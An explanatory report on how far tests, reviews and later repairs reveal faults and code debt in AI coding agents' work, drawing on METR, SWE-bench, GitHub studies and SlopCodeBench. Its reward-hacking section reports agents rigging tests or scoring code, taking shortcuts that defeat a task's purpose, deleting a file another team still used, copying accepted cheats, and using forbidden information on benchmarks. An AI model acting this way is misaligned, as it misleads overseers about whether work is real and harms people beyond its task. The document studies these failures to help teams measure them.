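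## Defects that pass the tests

If nobody reads the agent's tests for the cancel button, they look like proof that the button works. One test places a €60 order, marks the parcel as sent, cancels the order and checks that €60 goes back to the customer's card. It passes, but the manager would have wanted no refund until the parcel came back. The test shows only that the code follows the agent's guess.

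The test can also make the mistake harder to fix. When a programmer later corrects the refund rule, the test fails, and she may think she has broken something. Another agent, told to get all the tests passing, might put the old rule back.

Tests also cover only the cases somebody chose. Suppose a customer paid €30 by card and €30 with a gift voucher, and the agent's code refunds all €60 to her card, which turns the voucher into cash. The tests still pass because none of them uses a voucher.

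FrontierCode, a benchmark published in June 2026 by the AI company Cognition, checks whether the tests an agent writes fail when they run on broken code, according to AI Beat (2026). This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did. The check would not catch the refund test, because that test does fail if the refund code stops working.

### Would maintainers merge what passed?

The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the software projects, so they can't contain the agent's own misreading of the problem. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before a repair. The benchmark then checks the model's change with tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, and with tests that passed before and should still pass.

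METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether these projects' maintainers would merge the changes that pass. It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They judged changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of these changes had passed the tests. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also judged 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written any of the changes.

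METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks because the code was an old version, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, which made things easier for the agents.

On average, the agents passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, but the maintainers would have merged their changes on only about 21%. The maintainers would therefore have merged roughly 37% of the agents' passing changes, compared with 68% of the human ones.

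The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, which shows how much these decisions depend on opinion. METR allows for this by treating 68% as the best possible score. On that scale, the agents' 37% becomes 37 ÷ 68 ≈ 54%, so METR concludes that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged. But the sample included only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That would put the agents' adjusted rate between about 47% and 69%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

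The comparison was also unequal because each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes too. METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

**A refused change isn't necessarily defective.** The maintainers gave each refusal one main reason:

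- the change didn't solve the problem, or had bugs
- it broke other code
- its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions

The reasons for rejecting changes shifted as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed and drew only complaints about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

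Maintainers refused changes much more often than stricter tests failed them, partly because of complaints about quality. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, about 17% of repairs that passed the ordinary tests failed the stricter ones. The comparison is rough because the projects and models differ, but a maintainer's refusal rate clearly shouldn't be used to estimate how many changes contain faults.

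Tests can also fail a good change. OpenAI warns that the tests in these benchmarks may be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change on only one task. This suggests the problem is uncommon in SWE-bench Verified, though the sample is small.

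The newest model METR tested is now more than a year old. FrontierCode addresses nearly the same question with later models. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what "mergeable" means for their own projects. Their criteria include correct behaviour, good tests, code quality and keeping to the scope of the request. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, found that even the most capable models of June 2026 struggled.

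FrontierCode's scores aren't directly comparable with METR's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the main score adds up weighted criteria, and a change gets zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. A model that scores 50% could therefore have produced many acceptable changes with small flaws, or fewer changes that were nearly perfect. Cognition publishes a separate pass rate, which is closer to what METR measured.

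### Fixes and reverts after the merge

A fault that gets past the tests and the reviewer may show up later, when somebody has to repair the code or undo the change. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such repairs on GitHub.

They detected AI authorship from code comments that credit a tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They then used rules and a language model to filter out comments that mentioned a tool for some other reason, which left 19,816 files with AI-written code. For comparison, they matched each file, where possible, with two human-written files of similar size from the same repository and in the same programming language.

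| What happened after the commit | AI code | Human code | Clear difference after matching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited again within 7 days | 0.4% | 0.2% | No |
| Edited again within 30 days | 1.3% | 0.3% | Yes |
| Edited again within 90 days | 2.0% | 0.3% | Yes |
| Fixing commits within 7 days, per 1,000 files | 1 | under 1 | No |
| Fixing commits within 14 days, per 1,000 files | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Reverted within 90 days | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | No |

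People returned to edit the AI code more often, and fixed it more often within two weeks. But 98% of it went three months without an edit, and reverts were too rare for the study to find a reliable difference. An edit can also be an improvement rather than a repair. The study counted a commit as a fix only if its message contained a word such as "fix" or "revert", so it missed repairs described in other words.

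The comparison with human code has a more serious problem. The commits that contained the human-written files changed an average of 345 files each, compared with 93 for the AI code. Some of the human files may have been added in bulk, for example by copying a whole library into the project, and people rarely edit such files afterwards. Merge commits, which join two lines of work, made up 12.6% of the AI commits but none of the human ones. It seems unlikely that the projects' human developers never merged anything, so the two groups probably differ in more than who wrote the code. Those other differences could explain much of the sevenfold gap in later edits.

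Using comments to detect AI-written code mislabels some files. In samples the team checked by hand, 12 to 15% of the files labelled as AI-written were not. Some of the "human" files must also contain AI code that nobody credited. Both errors make the two groups look more alike than they are. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also differ from those who don't, which could bias the results in either direction.

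Most of the credited tools were general chatbots, and the data stops in 2025. People probably asked a chatbot for much of this code and pasted it in, so the study is weak evidence about agents that write and submit whole changes. A better study would use pull requests that agents submitted under their own names, so that authorship is clear, and follow each merged change for a year.

### Security faults

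Security faults get past tests easily because tests mostly check that permitted actions work, while an attacker tries actions that should fail. The shop's agent might write a test in which a customer logs in and cancels her own order. That test would pass even if the code never checked whose order it was and so let her cancel a stranger's order by changing the number in the web address.

Mao and colleagues ran the same files through CodeQL, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. The table gives its security alerts per 1,000 lines:

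| Type of alert | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| High risk | 0.934 | 0.464 |
| Medium risk | 0.282 | 0.182 |
| High risk, JavaScript only | 4.02 | 1.14 |
| High risk, Python only | 0.551 | 0.453 |
| High risk, TypeScript only | 0.078 | 0.794 |

The AI code had twice as many high-risk alerts per line, but slightly fewer critical ones. Much of the doubling appears to come from JavaScript, which was one of the two most common languages in the collection, along with Python. In Python, the gap was small. In TypeScript, the human code had ten times as many high-risk alerts. The reversal between JavaScript and TypeScript, which are similar languages, suggests that the kinds of project in each group matter at least as much as who wrote the code. The paper also gives no margins of error for these counts.

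AI-written files contained about twice as many access keys and tokens as human-written files (0.19 per 10,000 lines, against 0.10), but contained passwords less often. A leaked key can cause great damage, as PocketOS found when an agent took one from an unrelated file.

An alert marks a possible fault, and the team didn't confirm which alerts an attacker could exploit. Counting per line also makes wordy code look better. If two programs do the same job and contain one fault each, the one with twice as many lines has half the fault density. The AI functions in this study were longer on average, so the difference per function may be larger than the table shows. CodeQL would also probably miss the fault in the cancel button, because the rule that only the buyer may cancel an order isn't a general pattern it can check for.

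### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can also get a test to pass without solving the problem. Suppose the test for the delivery fee places its €50 order under the name "Test Customer". The agent could waive the fee for anyone with that name, or rewrite the test to require a fee. Either way the test passes, and real customers still pay for delivery. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

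Measuring whether agents take shortcuts is difficult because somebody has to decide what counts as one. Efroni notes that human inspectors and language models can both be unreliable judges, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

The most recent comparison of models comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan built the scenarios itself and keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of conduct that counted as cheating:

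- tampering with the program that scores the work
- reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose
- crossing a boundary the agent should have respected

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate has a large margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

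These rates don't show how often a passing pull request is a fake. The scenarios test whether an agent will cheat when it has the chance, and everyday work may offer fewer chances. The definition also covers much more than faking a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which is closer to the PocketOS deletion than to a rigged test. Still, the results suggest that a team's choice of model strongly affects how far it can trust a passing test. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

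Agents' knowledge of the acceptance rule may also matter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Many teams effectively apply this rule by merging whatever passes the tests.

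Cheating also spread between agents that could see one another's submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Among agents that had once seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These were also constructed experiments, but they resemble a repository where agents read earlier pull requests, including rejected ones. A reviewer who rejects a rigged test may therefore also need to hide it from other agents.

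Sometimes an agent passes a benchmark by finding the answer rather than working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of agents' runs and found cases, for example on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents used information they wouldn't have in the situation the benchmark imitates. FrontierCode 1.1 scores such runs zero. The resulting code may be good, so this cheating need not harm the repository, but it makes the agent look more capable than it is.

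There is little evidence from ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Only 45 concern tampering with tests, while 1,566 concern agents that did more than the user wanted. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many runs went well. Test tampering may also be underreported, because a user soon finds out that a folder has disappeared but can easily miss that a test no longer checks anything.

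### Poor coding and wrong assumptions

More tests, a security scan or a second reviewer can catch coding faults, where the program doesn't do what the agent intended. A program can also do what the agent intended but not what the person wanted, because the agent made a wrong assumption. Catching that usually requires asking the person who made the request, or having a reviewer who knows what that person wanted.

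A reviewer often can't tell from the code alone which kind of fault it contains. For example, if the cancel button turns a gift voucher into cash, the agent may have forgotten about vouchers or decided that customers would prefer cash.

Experiments can separate failures caused by missing information from other failures by giving the same agent the same task twice, once with a vague request and once with a complete one. In *Ask or Assume?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 45.2% of tasks when requests were vague and 29.6% when they were complete, so missing information accounts for about a third of the failures on vague requests. In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94% of tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 25% when it had the complete requirements, so missing information accounts for nearly three quarters of the failures when it couldn't ask.

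The type of work probably explains much of the difference. An agent repairing an existing program can find many answers in the code, while one building a program for a new client has little information to work from. SWE-Clar's tests also required exact formats that nobody could guess, which raised its figure.

The remaining failures aren't all coding faults, because an agent can misread a complete request. SWE-Clar can partly distinguish misreadings from coding faults because it tested each agent's understanding of what the client wanted separately from its code. Agents wrongly described 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. In other cases, they described a requirement correctly but wrote code that violated it, which is a coding fault.

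Studies of real repositories can't distinguish coding mistakes from wrong assumptions about what was wanted. A commit message containing "fix" could refer to a slip in the code or to a refund rule that nobody wanted. CodeQL checks only for dangerous patterns, so it provides almost no evidence about wrong assumptions. METR's maintainers used a single label for changes that didn't solve the problem and changes that had bugs. It might be possible to separate the two using the maintainers' written comments, but not from the published results.

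When a team fixes a fault in an agent's work, it can record whether the right behaviour was stated anywhere the agent could have looked, such as the request, the standing instructions or the repository. If it was, the agent overlooked it or coded it badly, and better checking might have helped. If it wasn't, as with the shop's refund rule, the agent could have got it right only by luck or by asking.

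## Code debt and whether it accumulates

Suppose the shop's agent guessed correctly that the manager wants customers to get a full refund until the parcel arrives. The cancel button works as she intended, so there is no defect to fix. The code behind it can still cause trouble if the agent wrote the rule separately in every part of the shop that uses it.

In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared weaknesses of this kind to a loan. A team that releases imperfect code gets its software sooner. It then pays interest, because the code slows later changes, and repays the loan by rewriting the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses a research definition with the same central idea, in which code debt consists of design or code choices that help in the short term but make future changes more costly or impossible.

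Unlike a defect, code debt may never make the software behave wrongly. A code smell is a visible pattern, such as duplicated lines or an overlong function, that often signals debt. Most studies of code debt count smells because a program can find them, but an overlong function creates no extra work if nobody ever has to change it.

### One rule in five places

Say the agent wrote the refund rule into the payment step, the confirmation email, the monthly accounts, the customer service screen and the help page. A year later, the manager decides to stop refunds once a parcel has left the warehouse. If all five parts called one shared function, a programmer could change and test it in 15 minutes. Changing and testing five separate copies takes her 75 minutes, so the interest on this change is an hour.

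She also has to find the copies, which may not look alike. One might check that the parcel "has not been delivered", while another lists the stages an order goes through before delivery, so searching for the words in the first won't find the second. If she knows about one copy and has a 90% chance of finding each of the other four, her chance of finding all four is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. If she misses any, the duplication causes a defect, because some part of the shop still follows the old policy.

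Merging the copies into one function might take three hours, time the shop would recover after three changes to the rule. If the rule never changes, the copies cause no extra work and those three hours would be wasted. A bank loan, by contrast, accrues interest regardless. A count of code smells also can't show how much extra work a team's debt will cause, because that depends on which code people will need to change.

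### What AI-written commits add

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of weaknesses in AI-written code. It covers 302,579 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in 6,299 fairly popular GitHub projects. Liu and colleagues found the commits by searching for an AI tool's signature, such as an author address belonging to Anthropic or a line crediting a tool as co-author.

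For each commit, the team ran static analysis (automatic inspection of code without executing it) on the files just before and after the change. They attributed an issue to the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. A scan of the finished projects would also have found weaknesses that people had introduced years earlier.

| Type of issue | Number added | Share of all issues | Most common example |
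|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Code that catches every error, whatever its cause |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | A name that the program uses but never defines |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | A file path that an attacker could redirect |

Only 9.1% of the commits added an issue, but those that did added more than 17 on average. The share ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though the difference may reflect what people use each tool for. Most of the correctness issues are defects by the definitions used here, so code smells are the better measure of debt.

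One code smell came from Claude Code's work on ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages. If any error occurred while loading a file of saved data, the new code continued without reporting it. Anyone who later investigated missing data would have had no error message to start from. The project fixed the code within hours.

Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still there:

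| Age of the issue | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

If projects removed issues at a steady pace, far fewer old issues would remain. The flat pattern across age groups suggests that most repairs happen early and that issues that survive the first months tend to stay. But the age groups come from different projects and tool versions, which could hide a decline.

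An issue also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file, so fewer than 77% were deliberately fixed. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, about 14% were false alarms, and in about 15% of cases the program had wrongly judged whether the issue survived. Their accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 issues still existed, roughly twice the overall share of 22.7%. The sample may be untypical, but the gap suggests that survival varies a lot between commits and that a few very large commits could strongly influence the overall share.

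AI commits removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they added. The counting rule slightly favours the agents, because an added smell counted only if it was on a changed line, while any smell that disappeared counted as removed. AI commits added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

The number of surviving AI-added issues had passed 100,000 by February 2026, and the paper presents this growth as accumulating debt. The total would have risen even if agents' code had been getting cleaner, because nearly half of the commits were less than three months old. The total also excludes the older code smells that AI commits removed.

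### Why the missing human comparison matters

The count includes no human-written commits because, as Liu and colleagues explain, developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a sample of supposedly human commits would contain AI code too. This is a good reason, but without a human comparison the figures show only that AI commits add weaknesses and that some of these last, not that people would have added fewer. Earlier research found that code smells linger in human code as well.

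The right comparison also depends on what would have happened without the agent. If a programmer would have written the cancel button with three copies of the refund rule instead of five, the agent is responsible for two extra copies. If the shop would never have built the button, it is responsible for all five. A team planning maintenance has to deal with every copy, whoever wrote it.

Static analysis also misses debt in a program's overall structure, its documentation and the adequacy of its tests. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) lists 87 kinds of quality issue, going well beyond functional bugs. It draws on commits whose messages attributed a problem to AI code, 299 conversations with AI tools, and interviews with 20 people who use them. The list shows how varied the problems are but not how common, because the study started from cases in which somebody had already noticed something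 wrong.

### Copying code instead of reusing it

Duplication is the kind of debt in the refund example, and there is some evidence that agents produce more of it than people. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared agents' and people's pull requests in crewAI, a public Python project. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, so that two functions with the same job get similar lists even if their wording differs. For each pull request, they calculated:

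redundancy score = highest similarity between any new function and any existing one

The average score for agents was 0.287, which is 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people. This doesn't mean that agents wrote 87% more duplicates, because the score is a maximum. A pull request that adds ten functions has ten chances of a close match, and agents may simply have added functions more often. The comparison also covers only 617 pull requests from one project. Ordinary measures of length and complexity showed little difference between agents and people, so a team relying on those measures wouldn't have noticed any extra duplication.

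GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, has studied many more projects. Its 2026 analysis with GitKraken, another toolmaker, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of the total, code reuse fell significantly, and duplication was 81% higher than before AI tools. An earlier analysis, summarised in GitClear's *AI Research Background*, found that copied code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025.

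These trends cover all code, so they don't show who made the copies. If three quarters of commits had kept the old duplication rate, the AI-assisted quarter would have needed about 4.2 times that rate to raise the total by 81% (0.75 + 0.25 × 4.2 ≈ 1.8). An increase that large is possible, especially if AI-assisted commits are larger than others or if many developers used AI without recording it. But it is much larger than the difference in crewAI, and some of the rise may have other causes. GitClear also benefits commercially when managers worry about code quality, so the result would be more convincing if an independent team replicated it.

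### Do agents add more debt than people would?

The worry behind these counts is that code debt compounds. According to this argument, agents add debt, it stays in the code because nobody fixes it, and it slows later work. The team then falls behind and takes more shortcuts to catch up, which adds more debt. If any of these claims is wrong, debt may still do harm, but it won't compound.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not, a comparison missing from the count of AI commits. The researchers identified 806 public projects that had started using Cursor by a settings file that Cursor reads, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file. They then compared how the two groups changed. If warnings rose from 100 to 150 in a Cursor project but from 100 to 120 in similar projects,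 this method would attribute the extra 30 to Cursor.

| Measure | Effect of adopting Cursor | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

(The paper's discussion puts the rise in complexity at 25%, but the results table gives 41.6%.)

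The gain in speed came almost entirely in the first two months, but the extra warnings and complexity were still there half a year later. Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. In the analysis that accounted for project size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. This is evidence that the code was more complex for its size, though by much less than the headline figure.

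The result for duplication seems to conflict with GitClear's, but the program that counted duplicates usually detects only copies with at least ten matching statements in a row. It would miss a duplicated refund rule of one or two lines, and any copy that does the same job with different code. The projects also adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when its agent features were new or not yet available. Nobody knows how much each project used it.

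*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent agents on 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. An agent builds a small program for the first stage, then receives new requirements and has to extend its own code. It gets no record of its earlier reasoning and never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files and later has to make it work for five other programming languages. If it has written Python details into every part of the tool, it will have a lot to rewrite.

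The team measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions, and it takes two steps to calculate:

weight of a function = number of paths through it × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths ÷ weight of all functions

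Suppose one function handles every kind of cancellation, with 16 paths in 100 lines. Its weight is 16 × 10 = 160. Four smaller functions have 4 paths and 25 lines each, so each weighs 4 × 5 = 20. The total weight is 240, so erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or about 67%. A programmer who changes anything about cancellations has to work inside the big function, where a mistake can affect all 16 paths.

Erosion averaged 68% across 15 models, compared with 34% across 473 public Python projects. Verbosity averaged 44%, compared with 19% in the public projects. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, but in only 53% of the human projects' histories.

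The comparison between agents' and people's code is stronger for levels of erosion than for levels of verbosity. The researchers based some of their wasteful patterns on code they had seen agents write, so the verbosity score is more likely to detect wasteful patterns in agents' code than in people's. The comparison of growth rates is weaker still. The researchers found that erosion grew about five times as fast in agents' code, but they measured growth per stage for agents and per sampled commit for people. A stage adds a whole set of features to a small program, while a commit may change only a few lines in a large one.

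Agents in these tests also received no instruction to keep their code tidy. When the team told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 32% to 21%. Much of the difference between agents and people may therefore come from the instructions agents are given. The shop could put such an instruction in AGENTS.md.

### Does debt slow later work?

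Even a large code debt matters little if it barely slows later work. To estimate this slowdown, He and colleagues tested whether projects added fewer lines after their complexity or warnings had risen. They report that doubling complexity cuts the lines a project adds the next month by 64.5%, but their results table implies a cut of about 39%. The table's estimate is −0.718 on the scale they use, so doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by 2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61.

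The average Cursor project's complexity rose by 41.6%, which by the same calculation would reduce its later output by about 22% (1.416^−0.718 ≈ 0.78). That reduction is substantial but far too small to explain why the early gain in speed disappeared, and the researchers agree that debt probably wasn't the only cause. They suggest that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it.

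Lines added are also a poor measure of progress. A project that replaces five copies of a rule with one function adds few lines in a month of useful work. And projects tend to slow down as they mature, just when they have become complex. The statistical method is meant to separate these effects by using earlier values of complexity, but it relies on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

Timing programmers while they work on the code is a cleaner test. In an experiment by Borg and colleagues, 76 developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them with AI assistance. Another 75 developers then each received one of these versions at random and had to extend it without AI. Nearly all participants were professionals.

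The developers who took over AI-assisted code didn't differ significantly from the others in speed or in the quality of their finished code. Random assignment makes this good evidence against a large negative effect of AI assistance, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. It had only a 17% chance of detecting a small difference and a 57% chance of detecting a medium one.

The experiment also took place in late 2024. Participants mostly used tools that completed code or answered questions, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. Each application had received only one new feature before the next developer took over, so debt had no time to build up. If the first developer had copied the refund rule into five places, the second developer would have noticed only if the new task involved refunds.

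Code debt may affect agents differently from people. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, while the share of stages passing the tests of basic behaviour fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Accumulating debt appears to explain this, but later stages also add requirements to a larger program, so they might be harder even if the code were perfectly tidy.

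Agents told to avoid bad habits wrote tidier code but did not pass more stages. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 passed every test on 18 of the 196 stages, down from 29 without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 21 to 18, and GPT-5.3 Codex stayed at 22. These results give no sign that debt was the main obstacle, since tidier code should then have helped the agents pass more of the later stages. However, the instruction itself may have distracted them from the features they had to build, and eight stages may be too few for tidiness to make a difference.

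Researchers could test whether code debt makes later changes harder by taking two versions of a program that behave identically, one tidy and one with heavy debt, and asking several agents and people to make the same change in each. Any difference in time, cost or mistakes would be the interest on that debt.

### Is anyone repaying it?

The balance between added and removed code smells in AI commits suggests that agents do a lot of tidying, but it doesn't show that they fix the most serious debt. An agent can remove a smell in seconds by deleting an unused variable. Merging five copies of a refund rule takes much more thought, and the static analysis in that study might not flag the copies.

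GitClear's figures point the other way. Programmers often move existing code when they turn it into a shared function. Moves of existing code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025, which fits a decline in refactoring. But a rise in new code could explain part of the fall, even if people refactored as much as before. A team that makes 25 moves a year would see the share drop from 25% to 10% if its total changes rose from 100 to 250.

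Niemeyer and Wessel (2026), in *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, found that whether code debt accumulates depends on a project's size. They compared the trend in each kind of debt across 1,091 public Python projects before and after generative AI came into wide use. In small and medium projects, code debt began to grow significantly faster. In large projects, code debt stayed stable and design debt increased, while architectural debt, which concerns how the main parts of a program fit together, fell faster than before.

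Large projects often have experienced maintainers and firm rules about what they accept, which could explain why they did better. They might also use AI for big reorganisations they had been putting off. The study compares each project with its own past and not with projects that avoided AI, so other changes during the same period could have affected the trends. Even so, the results for large projects don't fit the claim that AI makes every kind of debt worse.

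Little research has examined how long agents' code lasts, as opposed to how long the issues in it last. Mao and colleagues found that people rarely edited AI-written code in its first three months, but most of that code probably came from chatbots rather than agents. GitClear reported in January 2026 that heavy AI users produced 4–10 times as much durable code as developers who didn't use AI, and nine times as much churn (code changed or deleted soon after it is written). Their churn per line of durable code could therefore be anywhere from slightly lower than non-users' to more than twice as high.

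These heavy users aren't typical either, since they include many senior engineers and people at startups (Harding, 2026, *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*). Durability is also an ambiguous sign of debt. The shop's refund code may last for years because it works well, or because the team finds it too tangled to change.

### Piling up and compounding

Debt can pile up without compounding. Let *D* be the debt at the start of a month, *a* the debt that new work adds, *r* the rate at which existing debt causes more debt, and *s* the share that the team repays:

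debt next month = *D* × (1 + *r* − *s*) + *a*

Suppose a team adds 100 weaknesses a month and repairs 10% of the existing ones. If old weaknesses cause no new ones (*r* = 0), the total levels off at 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000, because the team then repairs as many each month as it adds. If *r* is 5%, the total levels off at 100 ÷ (0.1 − 0.05) = 2,000. If *r* is 10% or more, the total keeps growing. Whether debt keeps accumulating therefore depends on whether old weaknesses cause new ones at least as fast as the team repairs existing ones. Counting the weaknesses in each new commit doesn't show this.

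Code debt could grow if agents copy the patterns they find. An agent that finds a refund rule copied into four places may take this as the project's normal style and add a fifth copy. Something similar happened in SlopCodeBench when Claude Opus 4.7 extended one program over eight stages. The program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines. The agent wrote a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven settings and never wrote a shared function to handle them.

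But the benchmark's experiment with instructions suggests that *r* is low. If debt compounded, programs that started with less debt should also have gained it more slowly. The instructions lowered the starting level by a third or more in some cases, yet the programs declined at about the same rate afterwards, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. This would be expected if each stage added a similar amount of debt regardless of how much was already there. However, erosion and verbosity are shares that can't exceed 100%, so untidy programs had less room to get worse, which could hide some compounding.

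The Cursor study describes a self-reinforcing cycle, but some of its evidence suggests that the cycle limits itself. It estimates that more complexity leads a project to add fewer lines, and that the size of the code is the main source of new complexity, so a project that slows down should also take on new debt more slowly. The cycle would reinforce itself only if developers responded to the slowdown by writing worse code, which the study doesn't measure.

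Ordinary projects have not shown runaway growth in code debt so far. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 human projects before and after January 2024 and found that typical erosion rose by 1.4 percentage points and verbosity by 0.2. Both changes are small, but most of these projects probably made little use of agents in that period. Companies where agents now write nearly all the code could differ greatly, and no comparable study of them exists.

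The evidence for the compounding argument is therefore uneven. Agents do add debt, and some of it lasts for months, but it is uncertain whether it slows later work by much. Some simple code smells do get fixed, but whether deeper ones do is unsettled. Volume alone can still leave a team with far more debt than before. If agents let a team write ten times as much code with the same number of weaknesses per line, it will have roughly ten times as many weaknesses to maintain, unless it also repairs them faster.

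### Leaving the debt to a better model

Some developers see no reason to worry about code debt because they expect next year's model to be able to clean it up for a few dollars. If the cost of fixing code falls quickly enough, they argue, it makes sense to wait.

In the refund example, merging the five copies takes a programmer 180 minutes today. Suppose a better model reduces this to 30 minutes of a person's time next year, mostly for review. Until then, each change to the rule takes an extra 60 minutes. With two changes, waiting adds up to 2 × 60 + 30 = 150 minutes, so the shop should wait. With three changes, it adds up to 210 minutes, so the shop should merge the copies now. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for code that rarely changes than for code that people work on every week.

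It also assumes that new models will be better at this kind of work. SlopCodeBench gives a mixed picture of how tidy successive models' own code is:

| Code written by | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 48% |
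| Human projects (average) | 34% | 19% |

OpenAI's models came to write much tidier code and Anthropic's slightly less tidy code, though all seven models improved at other tasks, so tidiness evidently doesn't always improve with other abilities. The strongest models of late 2026 are several versions newer, so these figures may understate what agents can do now. The benchmark also measures how much debt a model creates in its own small programs, but not how well it cleans up a large repository that other people and agents wrote.

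Agents can probably already repay the simpler debt. They remove hundreds of thousands of code smells in ordinary use, and running them costs little compared with a programmer's time. This is a reason to repay such debt now. If an agent can merge the refund copies today with 30 minutes of review, the shop gains nothing by waiting for next year's model, and the copies may cause extra work until then.

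Reviewing a refactoring could become more work than writing it, because someone has to make sure it hasn't changed the program's behaviour. Tests help, but the shop's tests may cover only some of the five places. The more debt a team leaves for one big clean-up, the larger the pull requests and the harder they are to check.

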